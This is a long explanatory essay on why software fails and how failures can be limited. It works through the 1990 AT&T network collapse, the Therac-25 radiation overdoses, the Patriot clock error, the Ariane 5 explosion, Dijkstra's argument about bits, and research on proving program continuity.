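Supporters of missile defense cited the telephone network as a precedent. The network had carried calls every day for decades, while nobody could try out a missile defense in a real war. Buchsbaum, the Bell Laboratories executive, made the comparison at a Senate hearing on 3 December 1985. Gordon (1985) reported in the *New York Times* article *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Buchsbaum thought some critics were demanding perfect software. Buchsbaum argued that a large system can make up for errors, and that the telephone network "as a whole is more reliable than its individual components".

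This fairly described the network on an ordinary day. Its long-distance switches were computers that passed calls on toward their destinations. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper based on press reports and books, states that each of AT&T's switches had 14 possible routes for a call. A call could get through even when several routes were closed, but the extra routes, like the spare computers in a missile defense, would give little protection if a single cause could disable them all.

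Parnas replied at the hearing that the telephone system had been used extensively and did not have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail. The Office of Technology Assessment, whose checklist for dependable systems the telephone network passed on every point, later gave more reasons. Telephone engineers can measure traffic and compare it with mathematical models, and they design many of the signals the network has to handle. People who tamper with the network usually want to use it, so they have little reason to wreck it. Each new switching system is a small change from the last, and if it works badly, the company can bring back the old one while engineers repair the new one.

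Telephone companies needed that option. Designers and maintainers of Bell Laboratories' switching systems wrote to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, however rigorous the tests, and that even the simplest software upgrade introduces serious errors. They estimated about one error per thousand lines of code. A switch with several million lines would therefore start work with several thousand errors, many of which its engineers would find only through use.

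The network also nearly met the four conditions under which Parnas had seen fail-soft software succeed. Engineers had long records of past failures, switches seldom failed together, there were spare routes, and a caller who could not get through could dial again. In December 1989 AT&T unknowingly removed the second condition by installing the same faulty update in all its long-distance switches, which could then fail together.

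### Nine hours in January

AT&T had 114 of these switches, of a type called the 4ESS, and they carried more than 70 percent of the country's long-distance traffic. They arranged calls by exchanging messages over a separate signaling network. AT&T (1990), in a technical account that it released within two weeks of the failure, gives this sequence for Monday, 15 January:

1. At about 2:30 p.m. a switch in New York City had a minor hardware problem. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, which was routine, and automatic messages told the switches connected to it to send no calls. They recorded it as out of service.
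2. The New York switch recovered and began sending out calls again. When the first one reached a neighboring switch, a processor there began updating its map of which switches were working.
3. For several seconds during this update, a flaw in the new software left the processor vulnerable. Two more call messages from New York, less than a hundredth of a second apart, damaged some of its data.
4. The processor shut down to restart itself, and a duplicate took over. A second pair of closely spaced messages disabled the duplicate in the same way, which cut the neighboring switch off from the signaling network.
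5. The same thing then happened to processors in other switches across the country.

(Burke gives a different trigger for the first step, a self-test which found that the New York switch was close to its load limit.)

The fault was a misplaced "break", an instruction in the programming language C. Burke reconstructs the relevant part of the program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
choose by type of message:
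    incoming call:
        if the sending switch is listed as out of service
            if the write buffer is empty
                list the sending switch as in service
            else
                break
        process the message and set up the pointers
        break
do the optional work, using the pointers
```

The write buffer is a small area of memory for outgoing data. If the program was still handling the first message when the second arrived, the buffer was not empty, so the program reached the first "break". In C, "break" leaves the whole list of message types, not just the "if" around it. The program therefore skipped the line that processes the message and went straight to the last line. That line uses pointers, which record where data sits in memory. The program had not set them up for this message, so it overwrote information that the processor needed. Error-checking software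 detected the damage and shut the processor down. On this reconstruction, the program would have worked if the programmer had left out the "else" and its "break".

A fault's failure region is the set of inputs on which it produces a failure. Here the region depended on the timing of messages and on what the program had stored, as well as on the messages' content. Even if tests had passed with messages one second apart and a fiftieth of a second apart, testers could not have predicted from them what would happen at a two-hundredth. Closely spaced messages were common, since a switch at its full capacity of 700,000 calls an hour handled almost two calls every hundredth of a second. But they caused failures only when they came from a switch that had just returned to service, and the update ran for about a month, through the busy Christmas season, before such messages brought down the network.

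The failure is therefore good evidence that testers cannot interpolate between two correct results, but weaker evidence for the claim about the number of states. AT&T said that it had tested the update rigorously and that nobody could have predicted the combination of events. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note advertising a testing tool, argues that the testers had clearly never run the line with the misplaced "break" and would very likely have noticed the error if they had. It concedes that testers can run a faulty line and overlook the wrong output. Still, testing every line at least once is a far smaller job than trying every state, and it might have been enough here. Once AT&T's engineers suspected this code, they reproduced the failure in a laboratory.

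### Why it spread

A switch was supposed to be able to stop and restart without harming the rest of the network. Burke writes that the system was designed so that no single switch could bring it down, and that switches constantly checked whether the others were "sane" or "crazy". But every switch ran the same update, so a neighbor that took over some of a stopped switch's work was vulnerable to the same pairs of messages. The duplicate processor inside each switch ran the same program too, so it was no better protected. Running different programs in different switches might have kept this common-mode failure from spreading, provided that the programmers had not all made the same mistake.

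A failure of this kind dies out if each recovering switch disables fewer than one other switch on average. If each disables two, seven rounds are enough to reach all 114 switches, since 2⁷ is 128. At six seconds a round, that takes less than a minute. The actual average is unknown, but Burke reports that the network slowed drastically almost at once. It stayed unstable because each recovering switch sent out its held calls in the kind of burst that disabled its neighbors.

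AT&T's standard procedures for restoring the signaling network did not work, and its engineers realized early on that the problem was new. They had to infer what was happening from the messages passing between switches. They eventually stabilized the network by suspending signaling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors. Such a reduction helps disproportionately because, if messages arrive at random, halving their number cuts the number of pairs that arrive close together to a quarter. Call volume also fell during the evening, and the engineers cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m. The next day they replaced the update with the previous program.

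AT&T had introduced the fault in an update meant to make the network more dependable by letting switches reach a backup signaling network more quickly when the main one had problems.

Burke says that almost half of the calls placed through AT&T during those nine hours failed, more than 50 million in all, and that AT&T lost more than $60 million. The call figures imply about 100 million attempts in nine hours, although AT&T normally carried about 115 million calls in a full day and said traffic was lighter than usual that Monday. The most likely explanation is that people kept redialing, so probably far fewer than 50 million separate conversations were lost.

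Similar failures followed in June 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reports that trouble in one part of the network spread to other parts at both Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic, and that federal regulators planned to ask telephone companies for safeguards.

### Two years of outages

From 1992 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required telephone companies to report every outage that affected more than 30,000 customers. Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied the first two years of these reports, from April 1992 to March 1994, to find out why the network failed. His paper, *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997), sorts the outages by cause and measures each one in customer minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage in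 minutes.

| Cause | Outages | Share of outages | Share of lost customer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by telephone company staff | 77 | 25% | 14% |
| Errors by other people, mostly cut cables | 73 | 24% | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 19% | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 14% | 2% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 11% | 18% |
| Overloads | 18 | 6% | 44% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% | 1% |

Kuhn was surprised that software accounted for so little of the lost time. Software failed fairly often, causing a reportable outage about every 17 days, but these outages lasted two hours on average, compared with nearly 19 hours for overloads. They affected roughly as many customers as hardware failures did.

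The figure of 2 percent depends partly on how Kuhn classified the outages. He counted an outage as a software failure only if the program itself contained an error. If staff installed an update wrongly, ran mismatched versions or entered bad data, he counted it as human error. Adding those cases to the software failures brings the total to about a quarter of all outages and 9 percent of the lost customer minutes. Overloads also distort the comparison, as Kuhn acknowledges, because the FCC reports count everyone an overloaded facility serves, even though only new calls fail. If overloads are left out, program errors account for about 4 percent of the lost customer minutes instead of 2.

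The choice of years matters more, because the reports begin more than two years after AT&T's collapse. All 44 software failures in them totaled about 356 million customer minutes, which a single nine-hour failure would exceed if it affected only 660,000 customers. Two years of data can show that ordinary software failures are mild, but that is too short a period to judge the risk of a failure that occurs perhaps once in a decade and does more harm than all the ordinary ones combined.

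### What kept most failures small

The network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time in the two years Kuhn studied, which means at most about five minutes of downtime a year. He credits this partly to the manufacturers' careful software development, and he takes the low failure rate as proof that the best methods can produce highly reliable programs. His data do not quite prove this, because they also reflect everything that kept software failures from becoming long outages.

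About half of the software in a telephone switch only detected and corrected errors, but 31 of the 44 software failures happened while a switch was in recovery mode, as in 1990. Those failures lasted 87 minutes on average, less than half as long as failures that began in normal operation. Kuhn concludes that the recovery software was worth its added complexity, even though some researchers had warned that such software can make a system less dependable.

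He also explains the network's record with two terms from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. A system is loosely coupled if the timing and order of events can vary somewhat, and its interactions are complex if parts affect many others in ways that are hard to follow. The telephone network was loosely coupled because switches could send calls around a failed neighbor. But this required them to exchange information about which routes were open, which made their interactions complex. Kuhn attributes the 1990 failure to those interactions, since it began as switches exchanged information to establish whether another switch was working. He thinks the benefits of loose coupling still outweighed the added complexity.

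Loose coupling also gave people time to step in. Operators watched the switches around the clock and could usually change the software while it was running. Manufacturers could correct a switch from thousands of miles away. They fixed many failures in under an hour, often just by restarting the switch. When a switch ran out of alternative routes, staff could reconfigure the network by hand, sometimes within minutes.

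Buchsbaum was therefore right that a discrete-state system with an enormous number of states can be dependable. The telephone network had a steady operational profile, meaning that the probabilities of different inputs in actual use changed little. Millions of similar calls a day exercised the same parts of the program, and engineers could remove the errors that turned up. This did not protect against combinations of inputs that had not come up before, and nothing in the program limited the damage when one occurred. In most years, spare routes and alert operators limited it. In January 1990 the spare routes led to switches with the same fault, so only the operators remained, and they needed nine hours to end the failure. A Soviet missile attack would have been over in about half an hour, and Kuhn points out that a failure of a few seconds in the software that flies some aircraft may destroy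 the plane.

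## The Therac-25 radiation machine and the missing interlocks

Software that controls a dangerous machine can cause harm in less than a second, before an operator can step in. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died from the effects, although one of the three already had terminal cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

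The Therac-25 accelerated electrons and used them in two ways. For a tumor near the surface, it aimed a fairly weak electron beam at the patient while magnets swept it back and forth to spread it. For a deeper tumor, it fired a much stronger beam at a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-rays that this mode needed about 100 times the electron current of the other. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable, which the computer rotated to put the right equipment in the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror and a lamp showed the staff where the beam would fall. The danger was that the machine might fire the strong beam while the turntable was in the wrong position.

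The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built an earlier model, the Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. The Therac-20 was an older machine with a computer added for convenience. It could run without the computer, and it kept its interlocks, devices that physically prevent an action unless a safe condition holds. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and left out some of the interlocks, relying on the software to do the same checks. One programmer wrote that software over several years. When AECL analyzed the machine's safety in 1983, it excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

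### An edit within eight seconds

The Therac-25's program consisted of several tasks that took turns on one computer and left information for each other in shared variables. Nothing properly coordinated their access to these variables. The result was a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which task gets to the data first. It worked like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. One task looked up the settings for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about 8 seconds.
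2. The operator filled in the rest of the screen and reached the bottom line. A second task, which read the keyboard, marked the data as complete.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line before the 8 seconds were over. The program checked for edits only while it was setting the first of the magnets, so it missed this one.
4. A third task read the corrected entry and turned the turntable to the position for electrons.
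5. When the magnets were ready, the first task found the data marked as complete and went on to the next phase with the settings for X-rays. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.

This happened to a patient at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. He was prescribed a dose of 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations indicated that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, concentrated on a spot about a centimetre across. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's instructions explained only as a "dose input 2" error. It also showed a delivered dose of 6 units out of 202. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Three weeks later, she made the same correction while treating a second patient, and the same thing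 happened. Both men died.

After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the center's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they reproduced it. Hager had to practice, because the error appeared only when he edited the treatment data quickly. Operators learn to type that fast only with experience, which may explain why the center had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident.

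According to AECL's description of the program, the edits that triggered the failure fell between two kinds of safe edit. The program detected an edit made while it was setting the first magnet, and slow edits were also harmless. A tester who tried a very early edit and a slow one would have seen correct behavior both times. This supports the claim that testers of a program cannot interpolate between test results.

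### A counter that returned to zero

The last known overdose happened in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, and had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position before the beam could come on.

The program did have a check for this. While the machine was being prepared, a routine ran repeatedly, each time adding 1 to a variable called Class3. Any value other than zero made another task check the turntable's position. But Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command at such a moment, and the machine fired the full beam with only the mirror in its way. The patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000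 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

The computer started its tasks every tenth of a second. If the routine ran once each time, the check was off for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds. An operator who gave the command at a random moment would have had a 1 in 256 chance of giving it while the check was off, and a tester would have needed about 770 attempts for a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once. The true chance was probably lower, since the machines ran for years with few known accidents.

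The fault is weak evidence that software has too many states to test, because a byte has only 256 possible values. A tester running this routine separately, with the turntable in the wrong position, could have tried them all in under a minute. Leveson and Turner conclude that AECL did very little testing of this kind and relied mainly on running the whole machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL corrected the fault by having the routine set Class3 to a fixed number instead of adding 1.

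### The same fault in the Therac-20

AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's program in the Therac-25. After the deaths in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy center, checked whether his Therac-20 had the same fault, but at first he could not reproduce it. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. New students made many mistakes at the keyboard and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of corrections coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced the problem to the fault that had led to the overdoses in Tyler.

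Separate circuits in the Therac-20 monitored how the magnets were spreading the electron beam and could prevent the beam from turning on. The same software error occurred in the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. It killed two people in Tyler, where the machine was a Therac-25 and lacked these circuits, but in Chicago, where the machine was a Therac-20, it caused only a nuisance that had recurred since the center acquired the machine.

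Accidents seldom provide such a close comparison, although the two programs were not identical and nobody has reported the Yakima fault in a Therac-20. The hardware clearly explains the main difference in outcome, and the Chicago machine probably ran into the fault behind the Tyler accidents more often than the Tyler machine did.

The comparison supports the claim that software has no natural failure limit. Nothing in the Therac-25's program kept the dose near a safe level. The accelerator's strength and the time the beam stayed on determined the upper limit. A shutdown system turned the beam off, but only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The number of radiation bursts in that time depended on a rate set by the software, which differed greatly between machines. When several clinics reproduced the fault, they measured enormously different doses.

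Some of the Therac-25's physical parts also had weaknesses. The ion chambers that measured the beam became saturated when it was so intense and gave a low reading, which is why the screen in Tyler showed an underdose. They had left their normal operating range, like the latched-up analog circuits that Ewing described in the RISKS debate. A single failed position switch on the turntable could also give the computer an ambiguous position. AECL blamed such a failure for an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, although it could not reproduce the fault. The company redesigned the switches and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner think that software probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well.

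They still argue that hardware failures are easier to guard against, because hardware generally fails in far fewer ways than software. Nobody could have listed every way the Therac-25's software might fail, but there were only three position switches, so AECL could list every failure of a single switch and devise a code that would give the right position in each case.

An interlock is less of a natural limit than a fuse, since engineers have to decide what it should detect and connect it correctly. The Therac-20's circuits worked in Chicago because they responded to the state of the beam and did not depend on the program, so their designers did not need to know about the race condition. AECL later planned a similar circuit for the Therac-25, which would stop the beam after a single excessive pulse without relying on the software. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the changes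 planned after Tyler would also have prevented the overdose in Yakima if they had been installed in time. The company had been wrong about safety before, but this claim is plausible because such a circuit would react to a dangerous beam no matter which fault had produced it.

The Therac-20's interlocks made the fault harmless but also easy to ignore, and nobody in Chicago traced the blown fuses to the software until people had died elsewhere. Years of use had shown that the Therac-20's program was safe with that machine's circuits, but AECL reused parts of the program in the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that reused software is safe because it has been used extensively, and they regard safety as a property of the whole system that contains the software.

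### Limits built into software

Programmers can build limits into software as well, and Leveson and Turner recommend that they do. The simplest is a range check, which tests whether a number is between the smallest and largest acceptable values before the program acts on it. A range check works only if someone has chosen the right range for the right quantity. In Tyler, the beam current was normal for X-rays and the turntable was in a normal position for electrons, so both would have passed separate checks. Only a check on the combination could have caught the error, and the program does not appear to have had one. A program can also create a new problem by responding badly to a value outside the range. If an operator entered a dose below a certain value, the Therac-25's program used a different value from a stored table without telling anyone.

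Memory protection prevents one program or task from changing data that belongs to another. It could have contained a fault like the one in AT&T's switches, which overwrote data that the processor needed, if a protection boundary had separated the faulty code from that data. But it can't stop a harmful change that is permitted. The Therac-25's tasks were supposed to share their variables, so memory protection would have had to allow every change they made.

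A watchdog timer is a clock that restarts or stops a computer unless the program resets the timer at regular intervals. It can detect a program that freezes, but not one that keeps resetting the timer while working incorrectly. It would not have prevented any of the Therac-25 overdoses that investigators could explain, because the program kept running its tasks on schedule with the wrong settings.

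Schlichting and Schneider's *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983) describes a more ambitious proposal, a processor that halts after any internal failure before the effects become visible outside it. This would turn an unlimited range of wrong behavior into a single kind of failure, much as a fuse does. Other processors can detect that the processor has halted, read the data it saved in protected storage and take over its work.

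In *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), Schneider explains how to approximate such a processor with ordinary ones. To guard against one failure, two processors run the same program and three others each store a copy of its data. The storage processors record a new value only if both processors running the program request the same change at the same time. If the requests differ, the storage processors order a halt. If one storage processor fails, the other two still hold correct copies. Guarding against k failures takes k + 1 processors to run the program and 2k + 1 to store its data.

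Schneider shows that this works if no more than k failures occur, the processors fail independently, messages between them arrive intact, and the receiver can identify the sender. A perfect fail-stop processor is impossible with a finite amount of hardware, because enough failures could disable all the parts that detect errors. A worse problem for a machine like the Therac-25 is that every processor runs the same program. If two processors had run the Yakima software in step, both copies of Class3 would have returned to zero on the same pass. Both processors would have skipped the check and requested the same wrong change, so the comparison would have detected no error. Schlichting and Schneider treat program correctness as a separate problem and offer methods for proving it.

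Halting also has to be safe. A radiation machine can stop at almost any moment without hurting anyone, but a rocket in flight cannot. A shutdown rule contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 in 1996.

All these protections can reduce the harm from software failures, but they are designed limits, and the Yakima accident shows that such limits can themselves be faulty. The turntable check was meant to catch an error elsewhere, but the code that decided whether to run it was faulty. A fuse can be faulty too, but it doesn't need a program to check the current before it blows.

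AECL's final list of changes included a software shutdown after one excessive pulse and an independent hardware shutdown. An outside consultant inspected the code that controlled the beam's scanning and energy and found no path that would make it fail. But the code was so complicated that the inspection gave little confidence in it, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, wrote that nobody could be certain of having found every dangerous software error, but that he was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. Leveson's thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, reports that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, so the two kinds of protection are not always separate.

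## A gradual numerical error in Patriot and a sudden one in Ariane 5

The faults at AT&T and in Tyler made software fail on cases that lay between ones it handled correctly, as we would expect from the claim about interpolation. Two other well-known failures of the 1990s had simpler causes. In each, a program mishandled a number once it had grown large enough. The error in the Patriot missile system grew so steadily that someone could have predicted the failure by extending a straight line on a graph, while the guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket worked correctly until it shut down.

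### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot missile battery protecting the air base there did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

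Engineers had designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe, where it would run for only a few hours in one place before moving. Once the radar had detected an object that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next, then processed only the echoes from that area, called the "range gate".

The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started, and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits begin 0.000110011 and go on forever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining digits and used about 0.0999999046 instead of 0.1. Each tick therefore came out roughly a ten-millionth of a second too short. An hour has 36,000 ticks, which makes an error of 0.0034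 seconds. GAO lists how the error grew and how far it moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift grows by just under 7 metres an hour, so this part of the system had a sensitivity bound as good as a steel beam's. Patriot lost its target when the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery in Dhahran had been running for more than 100. (The distances imply that a Scud flies at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still four times the limit.)

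The Army had the data to predict this. American commanders did not attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on 11 February the office in charge of Patriot's software learned from the Israeli data that the gate shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. The shift was zero at the start, so a straight line through the two points reaches 50 percent at 20 hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released a correction on 16 February, but they never worked out the limit because they assumed nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero.

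According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents that put its arrival in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates could be right, because the software had to go to several sites.

Even in this case, testers could have missed the pattern if they had recorded only whether the system tracked its target. It would have passed at 8 hours and at 15, with no sign that it would fail at 21. To predict the failure, they would have needed to measure how far off the system was while it was still working.

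The truncated tenth does not fully explain the failure. Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too short by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about 2 millimetres. Skeel found that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion when they adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, but they had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a truncated time from an accurate one, and the whole error remained. As at AT&T, a change meant as an improvement had introduced the fault. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether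 Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.

### A number too large for Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) identifies the cause as a software fault in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's direction and motion.

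The unit was nearly the same as Ariane 4's. Its software aligned the sensors before launch and continued to do so for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let launch crews quickly restart a countdown that had been halted in its last few seconds, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably to avoid changing software that worked.

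One step of the alignment calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit 36.7 seconds into the sequence.

The program had no instructions for this case, so the unit's processor followed the general rule for such errors, which was to report the failure, save a record of it and shut down. This was reasonable for random hardware faults, because a second unit was running as a backup. But the backup had the same hardware and software and was on the same flight, and it had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go,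 and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

The calculation that failed had served no purpose since lift-off, and the program would have stopped running it about ten seconds later. This makes Ariane 5 strong evidence that software has no natural failure limit. A leftover mechanical part usually has to touch something important to cause an accident, but this leftover code only had to run on the same processor as important code. Physics and a separate safety device did limit the harm on the ground. The links between the boosters and the main stage broke, which triggered the self-destruct system, and the debris fell on swamp and savanna.

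The accident is much weaker evidence against interpolation. The conversion worked for every positive value up to 32,767 and failed for every value above it. A tester who got correct results at 10,000 and 30,000 could have trusted the conversion everywhere in between. The mistake was to rely on it outside its range, like loading a column beyond its critical load. The limit of a 16-bit number is also much easier to calculate than the strength of a column.

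Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, believing that these variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true on Ariane 4. But if the number grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, a fivefold increase in velocity exceeds any safety factor below five. Nobody seems to have checked the unprotected variables against Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

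Engineers could have found the fault by testing, despite the number of states. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed it. The project had planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations but decided in 1992 to use software models instead, because it regarded the units as already qualified and its test equipment could not produce precise enough signals. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the decision carried a definite risk.

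In both Patriot and Ariane 5, a number grew smoothly until it crossed a limit. Anyone who measured Patriot's range gate after 8 hours of operation could have seen the failure coming 12 hours ahead. Ariane 5's guidance data showed no sign of the coming failure, and to foresee it an engineer would have had to watch an unused number inside the program.

### Dijkstra's proof about bits

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist at the University of Texas, believed that abrupt effects were unavoidable in computing. In a 1988 talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he said that people can test a hammer on the smallest and largest nails and trust it for the sizes in between. He considered it highly dangerous to think of a program this way, because changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. He claimed that there is no meaningful measure of distance in computing by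 which small changes have small effects, "and there never will be."

After someone challenged this claim, Dijkstra (1992), in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, gave a short proof:

1. A memory has n bits, and each of its settings represents a value. The smallest possible change is to flip one bit.
2. Any two values x and y have a distance d(x, y). The distance from a value to itself is zero, and the distance is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), which means that a detour through z is never shorter than the direct route.
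3. Assume that small changes have small effects, so that flipping one bit never moves the value by more than 1.
4. Any two settings differ in at most n bits, so at most n flips turn one into the other. By the triangle inequality, their values are at most n apart.
5. But people use n bits to store whole numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, and the ends of that range are 2ⁿ − 1 apart. For two or more bits, that is greater than n, so the assumption in step 3 cannot hold.

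With 16 bits, the assumption allows stored numbers to differ by at most 16, but they run from 0 to 65,535. Getting from 0 to 65,535 takes at most 16 flips, so at least one of them must change the value by 4,096 or more. In ordinary binary notation, the most significant bit is worth 32,768 and the least significant is worth 1. A programmer could make every bit worth 1 by representing each number as a count of 1s, but 16 bits would then reach only 16, and reaching 65,535 would take 65,535 bits. Dijkstra conceded that by "never" he meant as long as people refuse to use exponentially more bits.

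The proof shows that storing numbers compactly requires some bits with large place values. Patriot's computer dropped digits at the low end of the scale, worth less than a ten-millionth in total, while the number in Ariane 5 needed a bit with a higher place value than its format had.

Dijkstra's original claim was broader than what he proved. His argument works only if the values are numbers along a line. If 16 bits control 16 lamps instead, flipping one bit changes one lamp, and the number of lamps that differ is a sensible distance that meets all his conditions. The proof also covers only changes to stored bits, not changes to a program's inputs, which come from a sensor or an operator. A program that doubles numbers turns 32,767 into 65,534 and 32,768 into 65,536. In plain 16-bit notation those two inputs differ in every bit, but the results are only 2 apart. The proof therefore doesn't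 establish whether a slight change in input makes the output jump, which depends on the program.

### Programs that change gradually

*Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) presented an automatic method for checking whether a program computes a continuous function. Their later paper, *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, adds sensitivity bounds and replies to Parnas by name.

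The most basic source of jumps is the "if" statement, since a tiny change in input can make the program take a different branch. But the output jumps only if the two branches give different results at the point where the program switches between them. For example, a program for the absolute value of x returns x if x is positive and −x otherwise. Each branch is continuous, and both give zero at the switch point, x = 0, so the output has no jump. The method checks that each branch of a program is continuous and that the branches agree wherever a small change in input could change which one runs.

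Ariane 5's conversion fails this check because the program stored a number for values up to the limit, but the processor shut down for anything larger. The engineers could instead have made the program store 32,767 for all larger values. The conversion would then have been continuous, since both branches would give 32,767 at the limit. The stored number would have been wrong but probably harmless, because nothing used the alignment in flight.

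In many standard programs, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Sorting is one example. If each number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1, even if some numbers swap places. The list 5.0, 5.4, 9 is already sorted. If its first two numbers change to 5.5 and 5.1, the sorted list becomes 5.1, 5.5, 9. The largest change in the input is 0.5, and the largest change in the sorted list is 0.1.

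The same program can be continuous in one output but not in another. If a route planner finds the shortest path between two towns and no road's length changes by more than 1 metre, the length it reports changes by at most as many metres as there are roads. But if two routes are nearly equal in length, adding a few metres to one can make the planner choose a completely different route. The output of a program that chooses the most valuable set of items within a budget can also change abruptly. If the only item costs 50 and is worth 1,000, reducing the budget from 50 to 49.99 reduces the result from 1,000 to 0.

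As with the beam, a continuous function can still change very steeply. *Proving Programs Robust*, by Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, gives the example of eˣ, which can magnify an error in x enormously.

These results refute the claim that programs are discontinuous by nature, but they are less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular system. The researchers acknowledge that complete software systems are rarely continuous, so the method applies to modules. It may also fail to prove that a continuous program is continuous. The method assumes numbers of infinite precision, whereas real computers round. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) points out that rounding can make a program discontinuous even if the program correctly implements a function with a sensitivity bound. With infinite precision, the Patriot fault would not exist, because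 one tenth would be exact and the old and new ways of converting time would agree.

*Technical Perspective*, a short companion to the 2012 paper, suggests that testing works as well as it does because programmers prefer ideas that are easy to reason about, and so naturally strive for continuity. If a square-root program is right for 10, 100 and 1,000, it is probably right for the values in between. This is plausible, but it describes what programmers intend, and faults occur where a program departs from that intention. At AT&T, for example, the misplaced "break" skipped code that the programmer had not meant to skip.

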